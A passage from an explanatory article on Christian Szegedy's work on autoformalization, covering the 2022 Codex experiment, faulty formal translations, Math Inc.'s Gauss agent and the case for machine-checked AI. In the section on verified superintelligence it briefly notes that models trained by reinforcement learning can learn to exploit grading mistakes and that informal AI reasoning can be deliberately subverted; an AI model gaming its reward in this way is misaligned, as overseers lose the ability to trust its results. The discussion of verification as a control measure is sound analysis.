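He also doubted that a machine could simply invent its own exercises. A program that plays go against itself always has an opponent of suitable strength, but a prover has no equivalent. The prover would need a measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody had one. It might also develop its own definitions that people could not understand.

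That left the mathematics people had already written in ordinary language. Szegedy proposed to train translation and proving together:

1. The translator suggests several formal versions of a sentence.
2. The prover tries to prove or refute each one.
3. Versions that are true but not trivial become training examples for the translator.
4. The better translator supplies more statements, and practice on them improves the prover.

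A stronger prover could also fill larger gaps in written arguments. Szegedy concluded that a system that learned both skills would be easier to build than one that learned either alone.

He expected the skill to carry over to programming because a programmer also turns an informal description into something a machine can execute. Learning this directly from descriptions would be hard, since no automatic check shows whether a program matches its description. In mathematics, the prover can at least reject false translations. Once trained on mathematics, the system could adapt to a programming language and produce a formal specification, the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. The original difficulty would remain, however, because the specification could still misstate what the user wanted.

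Szegedy did not expect direct translation to work, because mathematical papers leave assumptions unstated, borrow definitions from textbooks and use the same symbol in different senses. In his design, a network would take an image of the page and predict roughly where the correct formal statement lay in a space of numerical representations. A second network would start from known theorems and derive new ones in that direction. Every statement it derived would be true, so the translation could be imprecise.

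Szegedy saw several ways the plan could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop, or the system might learn one field but never the next. If the system accepted mistranslations as training examples, the translator would get steadily worse. He considered filtering the translations one of the weakest parts of the proposal.

The draft predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade. The published version referred to rivalling people "in the coming years", as quoted in mechvel's 2020 mailing-list message *Agda and machine learning*. Michael Harris questioned a related forecast of "human level" mathematical reasoning in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, asking whether there is only one human level.

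### Translating contest problems

Two years later, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the plan. Szegedy was the last of its seven authors. The team used general language models, mainly Codex, which was trained on computer code, to translate contest problems into the language of Isabelle. For the graded test, they gave Codex ten examples before each new problem.

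One case study used a word problem in which girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. In the correct formal version, n is a natural number with n mod 8 = 7, and the goal is to prove that n mod 4 = 3. Codex and the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model translated the problem correctly, but the PaLM versions with 8 and 64 billion parameters did not.

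Wu and colleagues graded Codex's translations of 150 problems by hand and judged 38 of them, or 25.3%, perfect: 17 of 50 in number theory, 13 of 50 in algebra and 8 of 50 in intermediate algebra. The most common fault was failing to match a phrase, such as "the greatest possible value", with the corresponding definition in Isabelle.

They then used the translations to train Thor, an existing prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the translations were at least grammatical in Isabelle's language. Thor proved 782 of these in the first round and, after training on its own proofs, 1,011 in the next. They tested Thor on miniF2F, a set of 488 contest problems that people had formalized.

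| Prover | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on translations | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| After one round | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| After two rounds | 37.3% | 35.2% |

Thor improved by 5.3 percentage points on the test problems. The abstract instead compares the final result with 29.6%, the previous record, which a different system had set. The exercises helped even though most translations in the graded sample had faults. This makes sense, because a valid proof of an unintended statement still contains valid reasoning. The gain is good evidence that translations can train a prover, but it does not show that they preserve the meaning of the original problems.

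### When the checker accepts the wrong theorem

One problem in the paper asks for the 100th digit after the decimal point of 1/7, which is 8. Codex produced a formal version that says, in effect:

Let x be a natural number with x = (1/7) × 10¹⁰⁰. Show that x mod 10 = 8.

Wu and colleagues list this translation as perfect, but 10¹⁰⁰ is not divisible by 7, so no such x exists. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof assistant would accept a proof that the last digit of x is 8 and also a proof that it is 3. Neither proof would establish anything about the digits of 1/7. A correct version would take x to be the whole part of 10¹⁰⁰/7.

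Another translation on the same list states that a sum of two distances is 5, when it is about 34.4. This mistake is less dangerous because a false statement can't be proved. The two errors suggest that the 25.3% figure is slightly too high.

People make such mistakes too. One of the examples shown to Codex asks for the minimum of y = x² − 6x + 13, which is 4. The formal version only requires a proof that 4 ≤ y, which does not show that y ever equals 4. The weaker claim 3 ≤ y is also true and provable.

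Szegedy's draft had suggested several ways to filter formal statements. The system could discard false statements and flag as suspect those it could prove without the facts the original text relied on. It could also translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Codex was better at translating in this direction, and Wu and colleagues judged 29 of 38 such translations more or less correct. However, they accepted small errors that a reader could correct, even though such errors can change a theorem.

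By 2025 researchers typically used language models to judge whether a translation matched the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared these judgments with human ones, after removing translations that the proof assistant Lean could not read. It concluded that published accuracy figures were largely inflated. Kimina, the better of the two specialised translators in the comparison, scored between 78% and 88% across two versions of miniF2F.

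Even if each translation had an independent 88% chance of being right, the upper figure, a paper with 20 statements would be translated without an error only about 8% of the time. "Is the formalization the same?" was the first of four challenges for large-scale autoformalization listed in a 2026 talk at the Topos Institute. According to the talk, the advances of 2025 had still relied on translations that people checked or corrected.

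### Which steps held up

The 2022 experiment supports Szegedy's view that translation can supply exercises missing from hand-made libraries. But it tested only half of his loop, because the prover improved while Codex did not learn from the proofs.

The experiment is also evidence against his design. Codex translated text directly, without page images or a search through known theorems, and its training data contained almost no matching pairs of ordinary and formal mathematics. Szegedy had expected progress in language models to help, but he had underestimated how much they could do on their own. His doubts about direct translation held up better for advanced mathematics. Given the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex did not distinguish a product of spaces from a product of numbers or sets.

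His forecast for mathematics has held up well, since AI systems produced major machine-checked proofs in 2025 and 2026. These experiments give less support to the expected transfer from mathematics to programming. Codex's results suggest a transfer in the opposite direction, because a model trained on code was good at formalization. On algebra problems, its translations overlapped more with human ones than those of the largest PaLM model did, scoring 57 against 50. Wu and colleagues thought Codex's larger share of formal training data might explain the difference.

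## xAI, Math Inc. and the case for machine-checked AI

Szegedy left Google in 2023 to help found xAI, whose main product is the general language model Grok. He stayed for about two years before returning to formal proof.

In The Information Bottleneck, he recalled building the company with its first twelve people. They looked for recruits with proven track records because the work of 200,000 graphics processors was at stake. He also discussed Musk's "dependency graph" and the need to balance long-term aims with demonstrations for investors. A second interview, The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025), covered Musk's long meetings and technical knowledge. Neither programme's outline links Szegedy to a specific part of Grok.

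Szegedy left xAI in February 2025 to work on formal mathematics. In *The Flip Side* he linked the decision to "verified superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and whose reasoning a computer can check. He was the second of the twelve founders to leave, after Kyle Kosic, who had moved to OpenAI in mid-2024. By February 2026 six had left, according to *Fortune*. SpaceX acquired xAI that month, and Wayt later reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that nearly all the founders were gone.

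### From Morph Labs to Math Inc.

Szegedy next became chief scientist at Morph Labs, which provides cloud computing for AI agents. In June 2025 Morph's system Trinity formalized a theorem related to the abc conjecture. The conjecture is that when whole numbers a, b and c have no common factor and a + b = c, the product of their distinct prime factors is much smaller than c in only finitely many cases. The theorem, which goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, establishes the weaker result that such cases are rare.

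Math Inc. grew out of this work when Szegedy spun it out of Morph. In December 2025, The Flip Side introduced him as the founder of Math Inc. and still the chief scientist of Morph. Math Inc.'s chief executive is Jesse Han, formerly of OpenAI, according to Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, a post by one of the company's investors.

Szegedy was still at Math Inc. in May 2026. AletheAI's *Leadership*, an undated web page, lists him as that company's co-founder and chief executive, with Michael R. Douglas as chief scientist. AletheAI plans to build libraries of machine-verified mathematics, tools for checking scientific software and markets that coordinate AI agents, according to its *AI for math and science, built by scientists*. It is unclear when he took the post or whether he gave up his role at Math Inc.

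### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

Math Inc. announced its autoformalization agent, Gauss, in September 2025. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools along the way. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, answered mathematicians' questions about the system on behalf of the company. Its first large project worked as follows:

1. People wrote a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that divides the proof into small statements and records which ones depend on which.
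2. Gauss translated the statements into Lean and tried to prove them, starting mainly with those that depended on no others.
3. When Gauss failed, it produced an analysis of the cause, such as a faulty translation, too large a step or an error in the blueprint.
4. A mathematician corrected the blueprint or added intermediate statements, and Gauss tried again.

The target was a theorem about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let ψ(x) be the sum of ln p over all powers of primes p up to x. The ordinary prime number theorem states that ψ(x)/x tends to 1. The strong version also limits the error. For some positive constants C and c, and all large enough x,

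|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C·x·exp(−c·(ln x)^(1/2)).

Gauss built on about 18 months of work on the prime number theorem in Lean by a project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao. That project had proved a weaker bound, with the exponent 1/10 in place of 1/2. If C and c are both set to 1 for illustration, the weaker bound allows an error of about 18% at x = 10¹⁰⁰, while the stronger one allows about one part in four million.

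Poiroux listed seven files of Lean code. Gauss generated four of them, covering complex analysis and the zeta function, whose zeros control the error in ψ(x). The other three came from the Kontorovich–Tao project. Some of their statements were changed to fit the new exponent, and Gauss repaired the proofs. Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* reports that the result has more than 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Dahme says the work took three weeks, but the summary of Szegedy's May 2026 interview gives two, compared with an expert estimate of another year.

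Comparing three weeks with 18 months exaggerates the gain. Jason Rute, who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that many people in the earlier project were still learning Lean. The blueprint was also unusually detailed. Adam Topaz thought most of its lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof.

The code drew mixed reactions. David Renshaw found duplicate lemmas and others that followed trivially from existing results. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all very basic, and expected a project that needed many new concepts to be much harder. Kim Morrison wanted to see whether Gauss could keep its proofs working as Lean and its libraries changed. Kontorovich called the work a great achievement with many caveats.

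Faulty translations were a problem here too. Rute gave the example of asking for a proof that 1/2 < 1. If Lean reads the numbers as natural numbers, division rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the proof shows only that 0 < 1. Gauss later skipped some of these mistranslated lemmas but used others. Math Inc.'s staff checked the critical statements by hand.

### Sphere packing in 2026

Gauss needed less help with its next large project, on sphere packing. The problem is to find how much of a space identical, non-overlapping spheres can fill. In eight dimensions the best arrangement, the E₈ lattice, fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25.4%. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 and later received a Fields Medal.

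Her proof uses a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It requires a well-behaved function f with these properties, where f̂ is its Fourier transform:

- f(0) = f̂(0) > 0
- f̂ is never negative
- f is never positive at distance r or more from the origin

If such a function exists, no packing can have a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2. Viazovska constructed one with r = √2. In eight dimensions, a ball of radius √2/2 has volume π⁴/384, which is the density of the E₈ packing, so no packing can be denser.

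Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in March 2024 (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). Bhavik Mehta, Gareth Ma, Seewoo Lee and Chris Birkbeck joined them in preparing a blueprint and a large body of Lean code. Math Inc. joined in November 2025. In February 2026, Gauss took five days to prove everything that was still missing (Math, Inc., 2026, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*). The team had expected to need another six months.

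Gauss then formalized the proof for 24 dimensions in two weeks. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the original paper, which Gauss turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. This is better evidence of independent work than the eight-dimensional result, though Gauss could build on the earlier code and the two proofs use similar techniques. Dahme ignored nearly two years of human work on the eight-dimensional case in saying that Gauss formalized both cases with "no humans in the loop".

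| Date | Result | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | De Bruijn's theorem | 3,500 | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 | 2 or 3 weeks |
| February 2026 | Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | About 200,000, including human work | 5 days, then 2 weeks |

Length is a poor measure of difficulty. The sphere-packing code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened it to about 200,000.

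The speed also disrupted the plans of Hariharan's team, which had intended to use part of the remaining work for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux conceded to Scientific American that Math Inc. had not fully considered the consequences and that it might have seemed to be keeping its progress secret on purpose.

### The case for verified superintelligence

Szegedy sees these projects as steps towards AI that people can trust without reading its reasoning. Language models produce arguments and code faster than people can review them, and a long argument can fail at any step. If each of 1,000 steps had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would be right only about 37% of the time. A second model can check the work, but it may miss the same mistakes. According to TWIML AI, Szegedy thinks informal reasoning can be deliberately subverted as well as wrong by accident.

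He therefore wants formal proof to underlie an AI system's reasoning. Even if the system is enormous and opaque, a small, fixed program can check its proofs. Users then have to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved, but they don't have to trust the system that found the proof.

Mathematicians already face a smaller version of this problem. None of them can check every result they use, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" that Lean relieves. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says it also lets mathematicians work with people they have never met.

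Szegedy also argues that machine-checked proofs are useful for training AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. If the grading contains mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them. Lean can check any number of formal proofs without human graders, and Szegedy expects the resulting data to help train models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

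For this he wants Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Math, Inc. puts its current size at about 2 million lines. Even the smaller increase would require about 1,650 additions, each as long as the 24-dimensional proof. Machines could produce them in parallel, but volume alone would not make them useful. Szegedy argued in 2020 that nobody knew how to make a machine choose interesting theorems.

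Software would be the first large use outside mathematics, because a proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while a test covers only some. Dahme compares Math Inc.'s plan with the business of Cadence, Szegedy's former employer, whose tools check chip designs before manufacture. He says the main commercial weakness is that software companies can usually release first and fix errors later, whereas chip makers have to find errors in advance because they cannot fix a finished chip.

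The physicist Max Tegmark independently reached a similar position. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes using powerful networks to write formally verified programs, then running those programs instead of the networks. In his tests, models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of the networks' knowledge in this form. If so, more capable AI would be easier to control.

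### What a proof leaves out

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves, and many important aims have no exact statement. One example, discussed in the Flip Side interview, is recognising cats. One can prove that a network keeps its label for a particular photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.007. Such a proof would rule out the small attacks that Szegedy studied in 2013, at least for that photograph. It would not show that the label is right, because nobody has a formal definition of what a cat looks like.

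A proof in science, such as one about how a protein folds, would apply to a set of equations, and only experiments can show whether the equations describe the real system well enough. Szegedy's hopes partly reflect this limit. According to the summary of The Information Bottleneck, he expects real guarantees in protein folding and chemistry but only in "parts of biology".

He responds to the objection by proposing to extend the range of things people can specify. Chips, software and physical models already have precise descriptions, and AI could make it much easier to write and check more of them. This is a good answer for a program that must never reveal a password, but a weaker one for a system that should act in people's interests, since people disagree about those interests and cannot list every situation in advance.

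Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is therefore the hardest test of the proposal. The May 2026 interview ended with the question of whether anyone can formally verify alignment, but the published summary does not include Szegedy's answer. A proof could establish some useful limits, for example that an agent cannot open certain files, but proving that the agent's aims are good would require a definition of good aims.

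Szegedy also said that he distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI. Verification does little to stop people from misusing AI, because if a system's owner specifies a harmful task, a correct proof shows only that the system will carry it out as specified.

### The bet on a superhuman mathematician

Szegedy's 2019 draft predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, by 2029. He later gave an earlier date for mathematics and bet on it with François Chollet, an AI researcher and one of his DeepMath co-authors. According to the podcast's summary, the bet is that AI "will hit superhuman mathematician level by 2026". The summary doesn't include the stakes, a judge or a test for "superhuman". The hosts still treated the bet as open in May 2026, so the deadline is probably the end of that year. At the time, Szegedy thought AI still needed better verification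 and a much larger formal library.

The evidence grew quickly during 2026. In February the First Proof challenge gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions, and they solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, a polynomial map is reversible near each point. The conjecture held that the map must then be reversible as a whole. In the counterexample the determinant is always −2, but the map sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse.

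Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saw this as a sign that language models could eventually become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had forecast. But the article also noted that current AI tends to show mathematicians how a result works but not why.

Mathematicians also do more than solve problems that others have posed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that they mainly produce concepts and understanding, and that theorems are only part of the result.

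Success on famous problems also does not imply equal success elsewhere. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the research group Epoch AI that the leading models tend to solve the same problems, while human mathematicians bring a much wider range of approaches.

Experts were divided over AI's mathematical abilities in the summer of 2026. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work "very shortly", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In August, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged that the models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. It still described some of their results as "stunning", including OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry.

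The outcome of the bet thus depends on the test. In the forecasting market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, a participant asked how to judge an AI that solves a famous problem but fails at things human mathematicians can do. The proposed test was whether a person with the same abilities would count as the greatest mathematician of all time. Results such as the Jacobian counterexample help Szegedy's case under that test, but they count for less if AI must exceed mathematicians at all their work, including choosing problems and inventing concepts. Neither he nor Chollet appears to have announced a settlement by 5 December 2026.
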